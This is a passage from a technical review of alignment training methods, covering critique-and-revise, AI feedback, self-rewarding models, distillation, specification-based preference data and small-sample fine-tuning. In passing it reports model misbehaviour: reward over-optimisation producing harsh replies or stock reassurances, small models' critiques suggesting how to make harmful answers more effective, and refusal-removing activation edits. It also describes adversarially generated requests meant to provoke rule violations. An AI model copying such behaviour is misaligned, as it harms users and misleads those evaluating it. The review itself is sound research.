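Small models produced more harmful revisions when asked to revise without first writing a critique, while large models did almost as well without one. Even the 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The revision request already named the kinds of content to remove, so the model could improve an answer without an accurate critique. These comparisons use scores from a reward model trained on human feedback, and Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable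 at high values.

Too much reinforcement learning against the reward model caused a different failure, in which the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful requests.

### Constitutional AI in small models

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), models below about 50B often make an answer less coherent when they revise it. Bai and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this, because it measured harmlessness, not coherence. Later studies have tried parts of the method on much smaller models.

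Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages to Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to follow instructions by training on GPT-4's answers. It then criticised and revised its own answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revisions. Finally, GPT-4o compared pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang trained the model with DPO on about 5,000 of these preferences.

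The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. It dropped by one point on follow-up questions and by 0.2 on opening questions. The model also started ending its answers with repeated polite phrases, such as offers of further help.

Zhang calls the repetition model collapse and concludes that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, emerges only in larger models. The experiment gives little support for such a threshold because it included no larger model for comparison. Zhang traced the repetition to emojis repeated many times in the revisions, which a simple filter might have removed. The model also went through each stage only once, so this was not collapse over many rounds of training on a model's own output. Because GPT-4o supplied the preferences, the results do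 not show whether the 8B model could have judged its own answers. Nevertheless, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the Llama 3 8B result as evidence that this kind of data can cause collapse in smaller models.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, compared four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first altered each model's internal activity to stop it refusing requests, so that any improvement would come from self-criticism. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests, criticised its answers and rewrote them. The researchers did not train the models on the results.

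The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B produced far fewer harmful answers after revision, but Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved little. Gemma and Qwen usually failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The standard Llama model often noticed the harm but only added a warning to the dangerous content. The other Llama model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had the best results but scored lowest of the four on a general knowledge test.

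Models of nearly the same size therefore differed greatly, and general knowledge did not predict which would do well. However, the alteration damaged some models more than others. Qwen's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgment fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It still scored between 67% and 88% on multiple-choice questions about safety. It could apparently recognise harm when given a choice of answers, but often failed to do so in an open-ended critique.

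Small models can also learn to criticise better. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft an answer, check it against a list of principles and revise it if necessary. The training principles varied from prompt to prompt, so the models had to learn the procedure rather than a fixed set of values. The reward depended on whether a judge model preferred the revision to the draft, and the draft to what the original model would have written. The second comparison kept models from writing bad drafts that were easy to improve.

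A judge model compared answers from the trained models with answers from untrained models that had been instructed to criticise and revise. On principles held back from training, it preferred the trained models' answers 67–87% of the time. The method also worked when the original version of each model acted as the judge during training. This is good evidence against a threshold of 50B parameters. But GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the critiques and revisions from which the models first learned the procedure, so the experiment does not show that a 7B model could have started without that help.

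### Preferences from a model: RLAIF

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, uses a model's preferences without the critiques and revisions. The DITTO paper cites work by Lee and colleagues for contrast. Their main experiment began with PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. They had a labelling model compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on its choices, and used the reward model to train the summariser with reinforcement learning.

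When PaLM 2 L, a much larger model, was the labeller, people preferred the trained summariser's output to the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for training on human preferences. With PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, the rate was 68%, not significantly lower than with PaLM 2 L. The trained models wrote longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. After correction for length, the rate was 59% with either labeller.

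The similar results are surprising because the small labeller agreed with people much less often.

| Labeller | Agreement with human preferences | Chose the same position after a swap | Implied agreement on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% |

The group showed every pair in both orders. On 56% of pairs, the smallest model chose the same position both times, nearly always the second, so its choice depended more on position than on content. The researchers averaged the probabilities from the two orders, which largely cancels this bias and leaves a weak preference instead of a confident wrong one. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the averaged labels on these pairs matched human preferences half the time. On the rest, the smallest model would then have been right nearly as often as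 the middle one. Much of its apparent weakness as a judge may have been sensitivity to order, which swapping the answers can reduce.

The small labeller and the summariser were the same size but were trained differently. A stricter test, on helpful conversation, used the same version of PaLM 2 XS as both the starting model and the judge, which scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 66% of the time, so the model improved without a judge better than the one it started as.

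These experiments do not show that RLAIF works when the model is bad at the task. The summariser had learned from human-written summaries, and the conversational model could already follow instructions. The labellers were also judging qualities that people broadly agree on, such as whether a summary is clear and complete. On a comparable set of summaries, human judges agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, about as often as PaLM 2 L agreed with them.

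### Self-rewarding models

In RLAIF, the judge usually stays fixed while the model it judges improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both answer and judge, so that training might improve its judgments as well as its answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model wrote the explanations and scores in the judging examples, but they kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

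In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote most of the prompts.

| Stage | Pairs judged as people did | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Mathematics, code and reasoning (of 10) | Other subjects (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1% | – | 3.93 | 8.60 |
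| With judging examples added | 78.7% | 9.9% | 3.83 | 8.55 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 15.4% | 4.05 | 8.79 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 4.17 | 9.10 |

The model's judgments became more accurate, but most of the improvement came from the examples selected with human rankings, which added 13.6 points. The two self-rewarding rounds together added 3 points, which could be due to chance with only 541 test examples. The answers improved more clearly, but they also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judged the comparisons in the third column, may have favoured longer ones. In a small blind test, the researchers also increasingly preferred the later versions to a model fine-tuned only on the human-written answers.

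Without the judging examples, the model sometimes failed to follow the scoring format, and its scores tended to converge on 4 out of 5. Pairs with equal scores are useless, so the first round produced only 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 for the model trained with them. The answers still improved, but much less. A weak judge can therefore limit self-training by producing too few preference pairs, even if those pairs are sound.

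The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as its training. The group's prompt awarded points one at a time for qualities such as relevance and completeness. Before training on any judging examples, the same model ranked 65.1% of pairs as people did with this prompt, but only 26.6% with a prompt that described five overall grades.

Other versions rely more openly on outside judgment. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, used a self-rewarding baseline with judging examples from Llama 3 70B. More rounds of self-training can also do harm. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that self-training can make a model worse even when its reward is not misaligned, because of how the optimisation behaves.

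### When judging is easier than writing

A common reply to the critics is that a model doesn't have to write good answers if it can recognise them. Feng and colleagues argue that ranking answers is much simpler than producing them. A written principle may make ranking simpler still. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) attributes the success of Constitutional AI to its prohibitions, which a model can check one at a time. For example, a model can check whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon without a general theory of what people want.

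This fits the experiments on harmful answers fairly well. Altered Qwen still did well on multiple-choice safety questions, and the 52B Anthropic model improved its answers despite inaccurate critiques. But not all constitutional principles are simple prohibitions. Under one principle used by Bai and colleagues, the judge chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge needs a good idea of what such a person is like to apply this principle.

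Vague principles lead judges to disagree. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from several companies classify the same conversations. When they disagree, a model finds the ambiguous passage in the rules and drafts a correction for a person to review. The models must come from different companies because related models share biases and may misread the rules in the same way.

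Replacing a broad judgment with a comparison can also help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into separately scored behaviours. For some of them, the grader removes irrelevant details from a prompt, such as the user's stated opinion, and checks whether the model's answer changes in substance. Noticing such a change is easier than deciding from a single answer whether the model was flattering the user. People still have to decide which behaviours the constitution requires.

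A judge may also apply the wrong standard. In tests for *Reflect* (2026), a model using an existing self-criticism method sometimes based its feedback on values it had probably learned in earlier training, such as helpfulness, rather than on the principles the researchers had chosen. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to refer to those principles throughout. Such a judge would pull a model back toward conventional answers, like the polite email about *Inception*.

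In mathematics, a written standard helps little when checking an answer takes almost as much skill as finding it. The self-rewarding Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over its two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics and proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps. Moral questions have no answer key to expose such failures. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training models to reward their own moral arguments makes them "decisive but pliable".

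Personal taste is even harder to put into a principle. Adding examples to the judge's prompt does not always help, even when the standard is common. In the summary experiment by Lee and colleagues, the judge agreed with people 77.4% of the time without examples and 69.8% with eight worked examples. The researchers suggest that the model could already do the task and that the examples distracted it. Examples might help more when the judge has not learned a person's taste, but it would still have to work out what they had in common.

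A preference on its own often doesn't show the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers were polite requests for clarification. A model might explain a preference for the second by noting that it was longer and named the unfamiliar words, but the person who preferred it wrote that the first sounded dismissive and slightly snarky. Likewise, if the participant in the email study chose the slangier of two drafts about *Tenet*, a judge model would have to guess whether the slang, the length or the joke had decided it, and a wrong guess would affect every later comparison.

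## Training on the output of a stronger model

In distillation, the student needs only enough general skill to learn from the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. Some available model must therefore already perform the task well enough to be the teacher. In an early example, GPT-3 improved more from training on its Self-Instruct data when a newer model had rewritten the answers.

### Teacher text and teacher probabilities

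The simplest version is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. The text leaves out most of what the teacher computed, because at each position the teacher gave a probability to every possible token and the text records only one. Suppose a teacher would open an email with "Hi" 60% of the time, "Dear" 30% and "Hey" 10%. A single email might show only "Hi". A student that trains on the probabilities sees all three options and their weights. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $\pi_S$ for the student, it reduces

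$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_S(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

at each position $t$, where $v$ runs over all tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. As Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, explain, developers mostly use plain text for reasoning data, because companies often withhold their models' probabilities and models from different families divide text into different tokens.

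In offline distillation, the student learns from a fixed set of texts, usually the teacher's. Later it has to continue its own text, which may go off in directions the teacher's never took. A student that departs from what its teacher might write once in a hundred tokens has about an 87% chance of doing so within 200 tokens, and its training says little about how to go on from there. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers while the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A common loss is

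$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The student gets a correction at every token, even when all its answers are wrong and GRPO would provide no learning signal. However, the teacher must give useful guidance on text it did not write, which is closer to recognising a good answer than to producing one. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that when teacher and student are badly matched, the student's answers can drift further and further from anything the teacher would write. Sampling answers once from the untrained student and reusing them throughout training often worked better.

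### Style before ability

In early 2023, many developers hoped that open models could catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT by training on its output. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5B to 13B parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

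Tests of factual knowledge gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Imitation data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The models trained on ChatGPT's output learned its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without this training also gave a list 13% of the time. The best imitation model did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one imitation model gave a confident overview and a list of differences, but all of it was wrong.

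Some of the fall in the table may be due to format, since the test counts exact matches and general conversations encourage longer answers, while the targeted data had answers of a few words. But general imitation data did not improve coding or MMLU scores either, whereas using a larger base model improved both. The group concluded, much as *LIMA* proposed, that a modest amount of fine-tuning only draws out abilities the model learned in pretraining. They also warned that training a model on facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

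This is less discouraging for alignment than it sounds, since developers often want to change a model's manner. The imitation models produced less toxic text as they copied the way ChatGPT declines some requests, without anyone having to write new examples of refusals for them.

### Reasoning that does transfer

Later experiments with more focused data produced large gains in ability. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat on step-by-step answers by the much stronger Llama 3.1 70B. They started with a set of questions, which a model could rephrase or use as a pattern for new ones, and used no human-written answers. The best results came from 100,000 synthetic examples per task.

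| | School mathematics | Database queries | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.0% | 23.7% | 47.6% |
| Student after training, best result | 68.2% | 74.1% | 78.3% |
| Teacher | 94.6% | 77.3% | 93.9% |

A student that fails six questions in seven can therefore learn a great deal from synthetic data if the teacher is capable, which is consistent with even the strong claim. Removing the teacher's wrong answers, about a tenth of the total for database queries, made no significant difference. Which model wrote the new questions mattered more. When Llama 2 7B wrote them, the student's accuracy in mathematics was about 15% lower than when stronger models did, even though the 70B model still wrote all the answers. Rephrasing existing questions was easy enough for the weak model to do without hurting the results.

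Distillation can also extend the range of problems that a model solves. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a verifier mostly did not extend this range. They ran the same test on a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts both had. They tested only one distilled model, but this difference would be expected if the teacher's solutions contain reasoning that the student would hardly ever produce by itself.

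In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better on every benchmark than a 32B base model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the averages as 71.55 and 58.45, but also cites a comparison by Mistral in which distillation led by only 60.71 to 58.91. Distillation also works for longer tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on 100,000 records of a teacher model working through computer tasks, and its average on seven tests of such work rose from 22.8% to 44.8%.

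### When the stronger teacher is the worse one

How much a student learns from distillation depends on more than the teacher's ability. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that students learned more from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points in programming and 2.6 in mathematics, although DeepSeek-R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on several tests. Raoof and colleagues likewise report that the strongest model is not necessarily the best teacher for computer tasks.

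The student's size may explain some of this. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH. They compared short solutions with long ones that often reconsider earlier steps, and a 3B teacher's solutions with a 72B teacher's. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Qwen2.5 student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
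|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The smallest students did better with short solutions and a small teacher, while larger students did better with long solutions and a large teacher. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, since one of the five tests has only 30 problems and a single extra correct answer raises the average by 0.7 points. The effect of long solutions is clearer. Mixing one part long solutions with four parts short gave the 3B student a score of 45.9, higher than either kind alone. The disadvantage of small students was greater for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and smaller for a model specialised in mathematics. General skills and some knowledge of the subject both seem to help a student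 learn from difficult examples.

Kajitsuka and colleagues noticed that this comparison lacked a baseline. When they added the students' scores from before training, most of the distilled students turned out to have got worse, so the original study had largely measured which teacher lowered its students' scores less. The study had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removes a strong teacher's main advantage.

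They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, and trained the students on every correct answer from each teacher. With 14B and 72B teachers, distillation consistently helped on 11 of these tasks. On eight of the 11, the smallest students still showed signs of learning better from the smaller teacher, so the mismatch is common. But where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

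*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account using a model that sorts inputs into two classes. The student starts with parameters $\mathbf w_0$ and has to learn the difference $\mathbf w_*-\mathbf w_0$, where $\mathbf w_*$ are the teacher's parameters. The training examples provide information only about the part of this difference that lies in the directions they cover, and a small student can learn only as much of that part as it can represent. Either limit can keep a student from benefiting from an excellent solution. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, so the account is more an illustration than an explanation.

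A mismatch between teacher and student also matters in on-policy distillation. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of several teachers was the least effective for a 1.7B base model. A teacher's effectiveness depended on whether its token probabilities distinguished the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two 4B teachers of broadly similar ability. The student was a base model, and the better teacher had been trained from a base model with reinforcement learning. That teacher's likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's. But even a similar teacher must provide something that the student has not already met in training.

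For a very small student, the most suitable teacher may be the student itself with a correct solution in its prompt. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that for a 0.6B model, this gave a training signal two to three times better aligned with success than larger models gave. For a 1.7B model, an 8B teacher was better on one of two tasks. These results measure the direction of the training updates, not the accuracy of the finished models.

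### Closeness against strength

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the question of closeness more directly in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, which aims to teach small models new subjects without making them forget what they could already do. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 23 datasets of equal size and measured how far each one shifted the model's probabilities, using KL divergence. The larger the shift, the more the model's scores fell on tests outside mathematics, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

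Their method, SynthSelf, starts from worked examples with known answers. A somewhat larger model from the student's own family rephrases each example. A program discards any version whose final answer has changed, and the student trains on the rest. The students had 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters, and the rewriting models had 7B and 14B. The group tested the students on chemistry, a mixture of four sciences, the use of software tools, and medicine. On average, the students scored 34.2% before training, 52.2% after training on the original examples and 56.4% after training on the rewritten ones. Their average on 14 tests of existing abilities fell from 42.8% to 40.5% after training on the originals and to 41.7% after training on rewrites by the 7B model.

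The group then tried two stronger models from outside the students' family as rewriters. In the table, "distance" is the average negative log-probability that the untrained students assigned to the rewritten text, so a lower figure means a closer match. Each cell lists the chemistry result first and the tool use result second.

| Rewriting model | Distance from students | Rewrites with the right answer | Students' score after training |
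|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.995 / 0.650 | 99.0% / 84.1% | 66.8% / 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.033 / 0.666 | 99.1% / 81.8% | 64.1% / 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.440 / 0.873 | 90.3% / 95.8% | 65.1% / 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.245 / 0.812 | 99.8% / 99.3% | 60.8% / 56.0% |

Students of the two closer models did better on average, by 2.5 points in chemistry and 4.6 in tool use. The tool-use result is more striking because the closer models were right much less often on those tasks. Koh and colleagues conclude that closeness predicts results better than strength does. With four rewriters, this is only a tendency. The 27B model was the furthest from the students in both subjects, yet in chemistry its students beat those of the 14B model.

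Strength still matters up to a point. The group turned to larger rewriters because methods in which a model teaches itself from demonstrations work badly at this size. When the small models rewrote tool-use examples for themselves, accuracy fell to about 60% and some of the reasoning went missing. The examples mattered too. When the same larger models answered the questions without seeing the worked examples, their students scored between 6 and 17 points lower on average, depending on the set-up. Only in medicine was there little difference, probably because the larger models already knew the material. A capable teacher can thus pass on something it does not know, provided that somebody else supplies it. (In this case the somebody was partly another machine, as GPT-4o had written the reasoning in the chemistry examples.)

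### Data from a written specification

Several companies publish specifications, long documents that set out how their models should behave. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such a document into preference pairs. The researchers drew ten sets of 8 to 13 rules each from OpenAI's specification. For each set, one language model plans requests designed to provoke a violation, and another writes them. A third model, the defender, answers, and a judge decides whether the answer breaks the rules. An answer that breaks them becomes the losing response in a pair. For the winning response, the model being trained answers the same request with the rules in its prompt.

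The model is in effect its own teacher. It answers with the rules in view, and training makes it more likely to give the same answer when they are absent. It must therefore be able to follow the rules when it sees them, but it need not follow them by default. In the published algorithm, the judge examines only the losing answer, so some winning answers may also break the rules.

Training on 277 to 720 pairs per set of rules raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did most of the scoring. The group used a model from the GLM family as the defender instead of the stronger GPT-5.2, which broke the rules too rarely to supply enough losing answers.

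SpecAlign depends on the quality of the document, as the group acknowledges. Any gap, contradiction or bias in its rules carries over directly into the training data.

### Documents that depict good conduct

Developers can train a model on documents about a world in which AI systems behave well, rather than showing it how to answer. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried this with compassion for animals, a value that ordinary alignment training mostly neglects. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write around 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, in which concern for animals was a normal part of competent work and helpful AI systems naturally developed empathy. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals.

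Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare after training on about 3,000 such documents, and 40% after training on compassionate answers to questions instead. The document-trained model also became more compassionate toward people, though the documents contained no instruction to do so. But the comparison is uneven, since the documents provided about 5.1 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The Gemini model that wrote the documents also judged the test, and it may have favoured responses that resembled its own writing.

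The advantage over question-and-answer training disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite earlier work in which documents about well-behaved AI systems had effects that persisted through later training, so whether the effect lasts may depend on how much of the training text carries the message and when in training it appears.

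A much more ambitious proposal would build the entire pretraining set for an advanced AI in this way. The text would portray people realistically, including their selfishness and crimes, so that the model could understand them. Every AI in the text would act for the good of humanity and comment on human misconduct. Special markers would separate the words of AIs from those of people, and software would keep the finished model in the AI's role. The proposal is attractive because the training data would contain no examples of bad conduct by an AI, whereas later training can only make such conduct less likely.

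The proposal would need up to a quadrillion tokens, roughly ten billion books. People could not write that much, so a language model about as capable as the new one would have to, even though its own alignment would be imperfect. Language models would also check, grade and edit the text in separate passes. The proposal thus openly relies on capable models, which is what critics of synthetic data object to. Its success also depends on the checking, because a subtle fault in the generator could appear in millions of documents and look like part of the world they describe.

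### What the teacher cannot supply

A teacher can demonstrate only behaviour that it can produce, perhaps with help from its prompt. A student trained on a thousand drafts like GPT-4's email about *Inception* would reliably write polite emails, but not in the participant's style. SynthSelf would not solve this even if the teacher could read the participant's real emails, because it preserves an example's final answer and changes the wording. In a personal email, the student has to learn the wording, and there is no final answer for a program to check.

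Gudibande and colleagues point out that a student also inherits the weaknesses and biases of the model it imitates, and that the abilities of that model roughly limit its own. The robot models that surpassed their scripted teacher did so only by practising with a verifier afterwards. Filtering removes only the faults that somebody can detect. Wrong database queries did little harm in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, perhaps because the mistakes were scattered, but a preference for flattery or stock reassurances would appear throughout the dataset and consistently bias the student.

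The first teacher cannot get its good conduct from a better model. The restraint that LLaMA copied from ChatGPT came from OpenAI's deliberate work with human examples and judgments, and the rules in SpecAlign came from a document that OpenAI had written. Distillation spreads the results of such work to many smaller models with little extra work, but it does not replace the original effort. The problem is greatest for the most capable model of its time, which has no stronger model to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that developing abilities beyond human intelligence may require better base models and more reinforcement learning. Somebody still has to show the model what is wanted when no program can check its conduct.

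## Fine-tuning on a small set of human examples

The simplest way to show a model how to respond is to have people write good answers and fine-tune the model on them. No model has to write or judge the data. It is less clear how much a small set of examples can teach, and how much of the result depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### A thousand examples

The best-known attempt is *LIMA*, in which a group led by Meta fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from websites: 400 answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories and poems from Reddit. The researchers wrote 200 more examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied requests but answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, so they kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length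 and dropped those written in the first person.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model with others on 300 new requests. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca, a mostly machine-written dataset of 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of its answers themselves and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

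In further tests with a 7B model, ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 6. More varied requests and better-filtered answers both raised the scores, but training on sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not. The group took all these results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that alignment mainly teaches a model which style and format to use. The evidence came almost entirely from human and model preferences, and a judge who likes an answer's style may overlook its mistakes.

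### Examples in the prompt

If examples only select a style, putting them in the prompt may be enough, without changing the model's weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, began by measuring how much alignment training changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens it did not rank first belonged to greetings, transitions such as "However", and refusals.

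These percentages understate the change. In an answer of 200 tokens, the base model would have ranked another token first at about 45 positions, and at about 16 of those the token used would not have been in its top three. The base model was also continuing text that the chat model had already steered in the right direction. Changing a few tokens can have a large effect, as with the hybrid model that recovered most of the gain from RLVR by changing 4% of its tokens.

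Lin and colleagues then wrote URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens with three worked examples and some general instructions. In one example, the user asks about torturing a friend who stole money, and the answer sympathises, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better. With this prompt, the average score of the Llama 2 7B base model rose from 2.90 to 4.33 out of 5, close to the chat version's 4.47. Plainer examples raised it only to 3.18. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B did better with the prompt than their fine-tuned versions. However, the researchers had modelled the examples on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and those same two models scored the responses. The researchers also thought that coding and mathematics might still need fine-tuning.

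*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that in-context learning fell short on newer models. The table shows the models' MT-Bench scores on opening and follow-up questions.

| Base model | URIAL prompt, opening | URIAL prompt, follow-up | Official fine-tuned version, opening | Official fine-tuned version, follow-up |
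|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The follow-up scores are weak at least partly because each URIAL example contains only one question and one answer. Adding a second exchange to each example raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44.

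The official versions had learned from far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, taken from a dataset built with the help of a strong language model. On opening questions, the two methods did equally well with Mistral 7B up to about 50 examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better when there were few examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. But the benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30, while fine-tuning continued to improve. On follow-up questions, more examples improved the results of fine-tuning but worsened those of prompting.

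Their other tests suggest that the base models needed little instruction. With suitable settings for choosing tokens, Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on opening questions with no examples, and the three URIAL examples added only half a point. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 when shown six questions with their answers, and still scored 6.98 when shown only the answers. When each answer followed the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13. The model could apparently learn what a good answer looks like from the answers alone, but mismatched pairs taught it to ignore the question.

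### What keeps improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

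$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

with a different constant $b$ for each model and task. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The relation can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it showed no sudden levelling-off at a few hundred examples.

The group had GPT-4o classify the mistakes on math and multi-step questions. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The hypothesis therefore describes style well but reasoning poorly.

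They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA version got 14.7% of the test problems right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the original evidence, because the same kind of judging can reward a chatty wrong answer over a correct one.

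The models may already have been able to solve many of the problems, but unreliably, so rising accuracy does not prove that the examples taught a new ability. Pass@k was meant to settle the same question for RLVR.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's weights $\theta$ and must score at least $\delta$ on a task $T$:

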